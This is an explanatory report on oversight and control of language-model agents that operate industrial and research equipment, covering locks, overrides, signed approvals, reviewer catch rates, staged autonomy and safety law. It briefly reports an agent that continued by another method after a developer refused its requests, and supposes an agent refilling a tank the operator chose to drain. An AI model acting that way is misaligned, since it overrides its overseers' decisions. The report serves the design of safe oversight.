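Two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. If an agent and an operator's script each add 0.006 m³/s through different inlets, each command is within the 0.01 m³/s limit that applies at 2.5 m, but the total of 0.012 m³/s exceeds it. An exclusive lock prevents this by letting only one program operate the equipment at a time. The Bluesky Queue Server does this for the commands that pass through it.

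To cover other commands too, Du and colleagues recommend enforcing the lock at the point nearest the equipment that all its users go through, including agents, control screens, notebooks and scripts. The Advanced Photon Source's accelerator software already has process variables that mark equipment as in use and prevent another automated process from starting on it.

An operator must be able to take control without waiting for the lock. The override should revoke the agent's lock, cancel its queued commands and start the fallback, without the agent's cooperation. It must also keep the agent from taking control back. Otherwise, an agent told to hold the tank at 2.8 m could treat the operator's decision to drain it as a disturbance and refill it. Joo and Kim's software guards against this by refusing an agent's commands for a time after a person changes something.

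Engineers should choose and test what the stop button does for each piece of equipment. Stopping the pump that fills a tank is usually safe, but stopping the pump that cools a reactor may not be.

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS manoeuvre or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust it. But people turn off protection that gets in their way, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At a plant, overriding the agent should not disable the interlocks, because they also protect against the operator's mistakes.

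### Harm from permitted commands

An agent can do damage without breaking any of these limits. For example, it could spend all day repeatedly filling the tank to 2.8 m and draining it to 1 m. The level and flow would stay within range, but if the tank holds an expensive solvent that goes to waste treatment when drained, each cycle would throw away 3.6 m³ of it.

Equipment can wear out in the same way. A pump may be allowed to start at any time, but frequent starts can overheat its motor. The unnecessary pump activations in Vyas and colleagues' mixing experiment, described earlier, would have passed a check of each command alone. Engineers can add limits on totals, such as six starts an hour or 5 m³ of solvent a day. Joo and Kim's limit on total change is one such limit.

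*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for judging the actions that language models recommend to plant operators. It sets a minimum period for simulating each action's effects, so that the model under test cannot leave out delayed harm by shortening the simulation. It also scores the diagnosis separately from the action, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous.

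Limits, like the twin's simulations, cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. If the agent fills the tank to 1 m with an acidic cleaner and then adds bleach, the mixture releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. The monitor, the barrier function and the overflow pipe would all work as designed but would not prevent this, because the level stays well below 3 m, the hatch is closed and every flow is within range. An interlock could keep the two liquids from entering the same tank, but only if someone had specified it in advance.

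## Human approval and how much authority an agent is given

An operator who saw an agent about to add bleach to a tank of acidic cleaner would probably stop it, even if no interlock covered the mixture. The main reason to have people approve an agent's actions is that they can use knowledge engineers never turned into a rule. But people get tired and hurried, and they come to trust a machine that is usually right. An agent's authority should therefore depend on its reviewers' track record as well as its own.

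### Five stages of authority

Engineers can widen an agent's authority in steps. For an agent that manages the inflow to a tank, the steps might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence that would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Fetch levels and flows and answer questions about them | It finds the right channels and reports missing or old values as such |
| Advising | Suggest an inflow to the operator | Its suggestions prove right once the outcome is known, and operators do better with them than without |
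| Running unseen | Generate commands that software records but nobody sees or carries out | Over normal days and faults, the commands arrive in time and stay within limits, and experts can explain where they differ from the operators' |
| Acting after approval | Send a command once an operator agrees | The plant responds as forecast, and reviewers have found little to correct in a test that shows they do catch bad proposals |
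| Acting alone within bounds | Change the inflow within a fixed range | Wider bounds need new evidence from near the old ones |

When an agent runs in what is often called shadow mode, operators can't see its commands, so their own decisions provide an independent comparison. If they could see its suggestions, they might simply follow them, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the suggestions were good.

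A clean record in shadow mode is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If none of n independent decisions was harmful, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful decisions is below about 3/n, or one in 2,880 for this agent. At 288 decisions a day, a rate near that limit would still produce a harmful command about every ten days. The 30 days may also include no pump failure, so engineers have to add recorded or simulated faults to the test.

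An agent can be at different stages of authority for different actions. It might adjust the inflow without approval, drain the tank only after approval, and have no access to the safety system's settings. If engineers replace its model or rewrite its prompt, the earlier performance record is for a different agent, and the new agent should first run with its proposals hidden from operators.

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars for the conditions in which an agent may act alone. At a large research facility, these might be certain types of sample, a range of beam energies and limits on movement. Outside these conditions, the system returns control to a person. More autonomy on valuable equipment would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use.

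### The ALICE detector's assistant

In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) plan this kind of progression at CERN. The Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) signals when particles have collided in the ALICE experiment, which cannot record physics data without it. When an alarm goes off, the operator on shift has to work out whether the cause is a brief communication error, a wrong setting or broken hardware, often from several screens and under time pressure.

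In the pilot, the assistant would read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents and suggest what to do, with its sources attached. It would run on an isolated network and could not send commands. Later, operators would get a few buttons called Quick Commands. Each would run a procedure that experts had approved in advance with bounded parameters, such as resetting a particular group of electronics boards. A command would pass through four steps:

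1. Software checks that the operator's role permits the command.
2. The assistant proposes it, gives a reason and shows the low-level operations it would perform.
3. The operator confirms it.
4. A separate service checks the detector's present state and blocks the command if, for example, the beam is in an unexpected condition or an alarm conflicts with it.

The last check matters because the detector may have changed while the operator was reading.

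Mermer and colleagues would introduce the buttons "as the system matures", but they set no score that the assistant must reach first. They propose measures including diagnosis time with and without the assistant and operators' ratings of each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An operator can rate a plausible suggestion as correct before anyone knows the cause of the fault, so ratings made after the repair would be stronger evidence. Another measure, the number of manual interventions per shift, should fall if the assistant reduces the workload, but it would also fall if operators stopped checking.

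### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m across Mars along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so people on Earth cannot approve each movement. They approve a whole route, send it and see the result later.

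Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude years of data and experience from driving the rover. Claude studied overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation system steered around obstacles.

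The engineers ran the commands through their digital twin of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. For example, they divided the route more precisely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. They had ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen, which showed the ripples more clearly.

NASA JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. This is compatible with the other account if "imagery and data" means the orbital images and slope data that JPL lists as Claude's inputs.

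A simulation can confirm that the rover will follow its commands over the terrain in its map, but it can't detect a ripple that the map leaves out. The reviewers had separate information about the ground, so they could check for hazards the simulation might have missed. Neither account says whether the original route would have caused trouble, and two drives are too few to estimate how often review prevents an accident. Sand can strand a rover permanently, as it did an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009.

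### Whole plans, single writes and sensitive steps

In a plant, designers can choose whether a person approves whole plans or single actions. A reviewer who sees a whole plan can judge the order and purpose of its steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. People seem to think harder about plans, although they may reject many because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a danger.

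A plan needs firm limits, since approving "adjust the inflow as needed" would authorise almost anything. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose human supervisor gives a single approval covering the objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The agent then submits samples, analyses the results and repeats failed measurements by itself, but cannot exceed the budget or choose a sample outside the approved set. The supervisor can revoke the agent's permission before its next action, but the stop button does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already started.

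Approving each write lets a person respond to new readings and stop halfway, but routine work produces many requests. In the magnet-gap scan at the Advanced Light Source, which had 30 points in each direction, the operator approved the script instead of answering 60 nearly identical prompts per device.

Many systems require human approval only for sensitive steps. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for X-ray experiments, requires a yes or no from the operator before a high-stakes action. Someone has to define which actions are high-stakes, and this can depend on the plant's state. For example, opening a tank's inlet is harmless when the tank is empty but risky when it is nearly full. Du and colleagues note that the accelerator control system at the Advanced Photon Source has no natural division between instruments on which to base an approval policy.

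Operators can combine these forms. According to Hellert and colleagues, Osprey lets operators approve, edit or reject individual steps of a plan, and saves its state while it waits. Operators can also type a short command during operation to turn on plan review or limit which steps need approval. This is convenient, but a plant should restrict who may loosen the settings.

### Tying approval to the exact command

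An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

The plant can also change after an operator approves a command. Suppose the operator approves adding water to the tank at 0.01 m³ per second for 50 seconds. The tank has a floor area of 2 m², so this would raise the level by 25 cm, from 2.5 m to 2.75 m, which is below the 3 m limit. If the command runs twenty minutes later, after a colleague has filled the tank to 2.8 m, the level will reach 3.05 m and exceed the limit.

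A cryptographic gate can prevent both problems:

1. Software freezes the script and its parameters, then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The operator sees the script, the parameters, the present level and the forecast.
3. To approve, the operator signs the hash with a secret key that the agent cannot reach. The signature also covers an expiry time and a condition, such as a level between 2.4 and 2.6 m.
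4. Just before the command runs, the gate recalculates the hash, verifies the signature, time and level, and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes 50 seconds to 500, the hash no longer matches. The hash must also cover every file the script loads, or the agent could change the duration there. An approval can depend on conditions other than the level, and might lapse when a new alarm goes off or somebody switches the pump to manual control.

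Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski (2026, *Applied Sciences*) combine OPC UA, the industrial communication standard, with a cryptographic approval gate, so that no machine moves without documented human authorisation. The model gets technical parameters from a standardised description of the equipment, to reduce the risk that it invents them. The agent can act only through OPC UA methods, which keep it within limits that the PLC validates.

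Graul and colleagues tested the design in a laboratory on one maintenance task and one scheduling task. The software took 1.7 seconds on the maintenance task and about 15 seconds on the scheduling task. Human approval added roughly 13 and 47 seconds, for totals of 14.9 and 62 seconds. Each figure comes from a single scripted run with one operator response, and the researchers present these results only as a sign that the design is feasible.

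A 47-second wait for approval harms a feedback loop as much as 47 seconds of model inference, so approval suits procedures and occasional setpoint changes better than continuous control. If nobody answers, the command should expire. The signature proves that somebody with the key approved the command, but not that they understood it in 13 seconds.

### How often reviewers catch a bad command

The largest test of approval prompts in these sources comes from software development. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and human reviewers stopped six of the 116 it allowed.

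Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, whereas a plant operator has training and a plant to protect. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Even so, a designer who relies on an operator to catch nearly every dangerous command needs evidence that the operator will, and these results suggest otherwise.

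Reducing the number of approval prompts did not help in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Fewer prompts might be expected to help because a reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats that attention as a budget and contrasts a system that asks five questions a day with one that asks five hundred.

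People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. A second group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Most of their rules were set to "ask", and when asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Some of the excessive actions, such as buying travel insurance, could seem helpful, so these rates may not apply to plainly dangerous commands.

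A confident suggestion can also change an expert's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. Training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone than the general public to follow an AI system's bad advice.

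The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval screen with a large "yes" button and a long form for "no" would therefore encourage people to approve wrong actions.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people tend to monitor automation less carefully when it is highly reliable, so a better agent could make its reviewer less effective. Suppose an agent improves from one harmful proposal in 100 to one in 1,000, while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 14%. The harmful commands that get through would fall from 4 to 0.86 per 1,000 proposals, a less than fivefold reduction from a tenfold improvement in the agent.

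### Advice in a simulated control room

Control-room operators, unlike programmers, have to work at the pace set by alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the participants were chemical engineering students, and the analysis covered 87 people. One group had an AI system that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed recovery steps. The closest comparison group had the same alarm priorities and on-screen procedures but no AI.

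In two simpler faults, involving the pressure in a methanol tank, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms. The third fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but was not significantly better at preventing the overheating. Ranking the alarms by importance, a much simpler measure, did reduce errors in that scenario.

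The experiment suggests that support which works during ordinary faults may add little in an emergency. It tested helpful advice, so it can't show how often operators would have followed bad advice. Amazu and colleagues also point out that operators who mostly watch automation can lose track of the plant's state, then have to take over suddenly when the automation fails. Returning control to a person is therefore a weak fallback unless the plant can stay safe while that person works out what is happening.

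### The case for review

The best evidence for human involvement comes from cases where people did more than approve an agent's actions. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility in New York State. One scientist directed a team of agents for more than 50 hours in total, while the agents operated an instrument, analysed the data and set up a program to choose the next measurements.

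For every recorded correction, the researchers identified who had made the error and who had caught it. The scientist caught other participants' errors in 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrections in the three experiments. In one case, the smallest step between measurements should have been 0.01 mm. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found the faulty code.

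Agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The percentages come from one instrument and one scientist and cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the number of errors everyone missed is unknown. Still, a person found faults that the agents' own checks had passed.

Unlike Anthropic's testers, this scientist and the JPL engineers looked at the effects of the agent's work, in plots or photographs, and had the time and expertise to interpret them. Because the command alone gives a reviewer little to check, an approval screen for the tank should also show the forecast level next to a reading from a second sensor, and whether the operator could undo the action.

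When a plant operator refuses an agent's action, the gateway should block every route to that action until the operator changes the decision. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method.

Plants can test how often their reviewers miss dangerous proposals as Anthropic did, by mixing in some that the software will never carry out. An operator who catches all of 20 planted proposals could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, so the test needs many more than 20. Passing it does not justify relaxing the plant's other limits. *Lightfall*, for example, leaves protection to the device controllers and safety hardware, and does not count its confirmations as a primary safety mechanism.

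### How far deployments had gone by late 2026

Operators' and manufacturers' own accounts describe systems at very different stages:

| System | Extent | Advice or action |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE detector's assistant, CERN | Proposal from 2025 | Advice first, a few approved commands later |
| Siemens' link between language models and plant supervision | Product on offer | Depends on what the customer connects |
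| Perseverance route planning, NASA | Two drives | Action after people approved the plan |
| Accelerator Assistant, Advanced Light Source | In the control room | Action after approval of every machine-control step |
| Agents at the National Synchrotron Light Source II | Three experiments | Closed loop, directed by a scientist |
| Air-handling agents in South Korea (Joo and Kim) | 14 test runs | Closed loop within software limits |

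Research facilities had given agents the most authority. Du and colleagues report that several accelerators now use Osprey, which can let an agent write setpoints directly, although agents on the team's own accelerator mostly read data. At the National Synchrotron Light Source II, the loop ran from measurement to analysis to the next measurement, but a statistical program chose the measurement positions. The language models set up that program and changed it when the scientist's goals changed.

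In industry, Siemens offers a server that connects models such as Claude and Gemini to WinCC OA, its software for supervising plants. Siemens advertises "AI-driven insights and automation", which could mean anything from summarizing alarms to changing setpoints. No account in the table names a factory or chemical plant where a language model changes live settings without approval during ordinary production. Companies do not have to publish such details, so some may have given models more authority than their public documents show.

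## What safety standards, official guidance and law require

Most of the rules that apply to an agent in a chemical plant predate language models, and not all of them are legally binding. An international standard binds a company only if a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. Government guidance is usually optional, while an EU regulation is law in every member state.

### Safety integrity levels

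Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Engineers start from a hazard, such as an overheating reactor, and define a safety function to prevent it, for example closing the feed valve if the temperature passes 350 K. They then work out how often that function can be allowed to fail.

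The standards group these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function needed no more than once a year, the target is a probability that it fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests without failure needed for 95% confidence |
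|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 |

The last column applies the 3/n rule from the shadow-mode example to the highest failure probability each level allows. This column is not part of the standards.

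A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from thermometer to valve. If the valve sticks once in every 50 attempts to close it, the safety function can't be better than SIL 1, however good the software is.

An agent that sends setpoints is part of the ordinary control system. IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be independent enough of ordinary control that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Unless the control system is built to the safety standard, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If it also performs a protective function, they may count on that function to reduce risk by at most a factor of ten.

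Giving an agent its own SIL would be hard. A simulator could run 300 emergencies in an afternoon, but the result, like a record from shadow mode, would hold only for similar emergencies and an unchanged agent. If the agent uses a hosted model, the supplier can update it. A model may also repeat a mistake whenever a similar situation occurs, so a failure rate averaged over many tests can hide a situation in which the agent nearly always fails.

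Testing a language model would not be enough to meet IEC 61508, which calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement through the design and code to a test. If the requirement is to close the feed at 350 K, nobody can identify the part of the model that does this. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

Process engineers often credit a trained operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk, even though they can no more inspect how a person reaches a decision than how an agent does. That credit depends on the operator having enough time and a clear procedure, and on decades of data about human error. Comparable data on agents may accumulate, but using an agent for the reactor's shutdown would still bring little benefit, because a simple circuit can compare a temperature with 350 K.

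### The ISO/IEC work on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI can work inside the safety function, for example by deciding when to close the feed valve.
- A conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write its PLC code.

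An agent that changes setpoints while a separate system can shut the reactor down is an example of the second. TR 5469 also recognises that AI outside a safety function can affect that function indirectly by changing how often the plant needs it.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. The *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the same three uses. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains the examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a plant shouldn't treat it as final.

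### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led it with its Australian counterpart, sets out four principles:

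1. Understand AI, including its risks and the training that staff will need.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established method would do.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

CISA and its partner agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" (OT is operational technology), because the models can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies say language models are typically used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Many of the agents described in earlier sections work much closer to the equipment.

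The guidance advises operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but does not forbid it. It warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or a second sensor to trigger human intervention. They also want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature reading. Unlike a bare requirement for human approval, these measures could help with the weaknesses of human review described earlier.

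The plant should be able to return any process to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for making that switch, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures.

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network, so that the AI never has a standing connection into it. This fits awkwardly with agents that write setpoints, because they need a way to send commands into the network. The guidance also accepts "brokered" designs, and a gateway like the one Du and colleagues recommend is probably the closest match. The agencies do not work through such a case, though, and all of their advice is voluntary.

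### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A July 2026 law amended parts of the regulation but did not change that date.

The regulation defines machinery broadly as a powered assembly of parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. A conveyor or a robot arm qualifies, and a reactor's motor-driven stirrer probably does, but a plain tank doesn't. Machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory is exempt. This exemption may cover some of the experimental set-ups described earlier.

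A manufacturer who builds an agent into a new machine must assess the risks, document the design, complete a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark. A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties. Several of the technical requirements bear directly on agents:

- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Connecting a remote device must not lead to one either.
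- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must record changes to its software or configuration.
- If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, it must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, but it does not define "self-evolving". A language model with fixed weights does not learn as it runs, but an agent built on one changes its behaviour if it stores notes and acts on them later.

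The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that could help here. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports on its status page, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, that experts from the member states and industry endorsed a chapter on cybersecurity and control systems on 5 November 2026. The editorial group responsible for the drafts on AI safety functions had not fully approved them by October.

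An operator who adds an agent to an existing machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the addition is a "substantial modification". A change must meet three conditions to count as one. First, the original manufacturer did not plan for it. Second, it creates a hazard or increases a risk. Third, dealing with that risk requires either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Adding an agent that makes a machine riskier does not meet the third condition if the existing protection is still sufficient.

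### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A provider, which develops such a system or puts it into service under its own name, must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. A deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. A plant that builds and uses its own agent can have both sets of duties.

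The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Earlier date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

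The National Law Review notes that Annex III of the EU AI Act includes critical infrastructure. The entry covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk, but one at a chemical plant normally falls outside this entry.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws. The omnibus moved machinery to a section of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Pressure equipment, such as a pressurised reactor, stayed in the section where the Act does apply.

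Under both annexes, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The omnibus defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for the non-safety side of automation or performance optimisation does not count. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose.

A plant that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original supplier must normally help by sharing documentation and known failure modes, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The plant would then have to demonstrate compliance without that help.

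High-risk systems in service before these dates are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. The omnibus does not specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as such a change, so a cautious operator would assume that it does.

### A reactor with an agent and a separate shutdown system

Suppose an agent changes the temperature setpoint that a PID controller follows in a stirred reactor. An independent shutdown system stops the feed if the reactor reaches 350 K, and the agent can't access that system's settings.

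The agent needs no SIL, but it can raise the one the shutdown system needs. Say that without the agent the reactor would overheat once in ten years, and that the owner accepts a runaway reaction once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in one case out of 500, a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If bad setpoints from the agent add 0.4 overheating events a year, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The permitted failure probability falls to

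(1/5,000) / 0.5 = 0.0004

which is SIL 3. With the old shutdown system, a runaway would now happen about once in 1,000 years.

The figure of 0.4 events a year is an assumption, and the plant has no good way to bound it for a language model. A PLC limit that rejects excessively high setpoints would help. If the limit is independent of the agent and is given the maximum tenfold credit, the agent adds only 0.04 events a year. The permitted failure probability is then about 0.0014, which is still SIL 2 but slightly stricter than before.

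| Rules | What is settled | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | The shutdown system must meet its SIL and stay independent of the agent | How many extra shutdowns to expect from the agent |
| CISA guidance | The agent should not decide when to shut down, and the reactor needs a fallback without AI | Whether choosing a setpoint close to the limit is a "safety decision", and whether a person should approve each change |
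| Machinery Regulation | If it applies, the agent must not be able to make hazardous changes to the 350 K limit | Whether upgrading the shutdown system from SIL 2 to SIL 3 because of the agent makes the addition a "substantial modification" |
| AI Act | Optimising production does not by itself make the agent a safety component | Whether the agent's failure "would endanger" anyone when a separate system can stop the reactor |

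Whether the AI Act judges the agent alone or together with the shutdown system matters most if the reactor is pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment, because the agent could then be high-risk from August 2028. An agent that can order a dangerous temperature is a danger to people nearby if it is judged alone, but its most likely failure is a lost batch if the shutdown system is taken into account. The overriding clause refers only to the AI's own failure, which supports judging the agent alone, although the omnibus's stated aim of not extending the high-risk category too far supports including the shutdown system. An owner who relies on including it should at least be able to show that the shutdown system would work for every setpoint the agent can send.

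The answer would be much clearer if the agent could also raise the 350 K limit. It could then disable the safety function, so engineers could no longer treat the agent as ordinary control, and its failure would endanger people under either reading of the AI Act.
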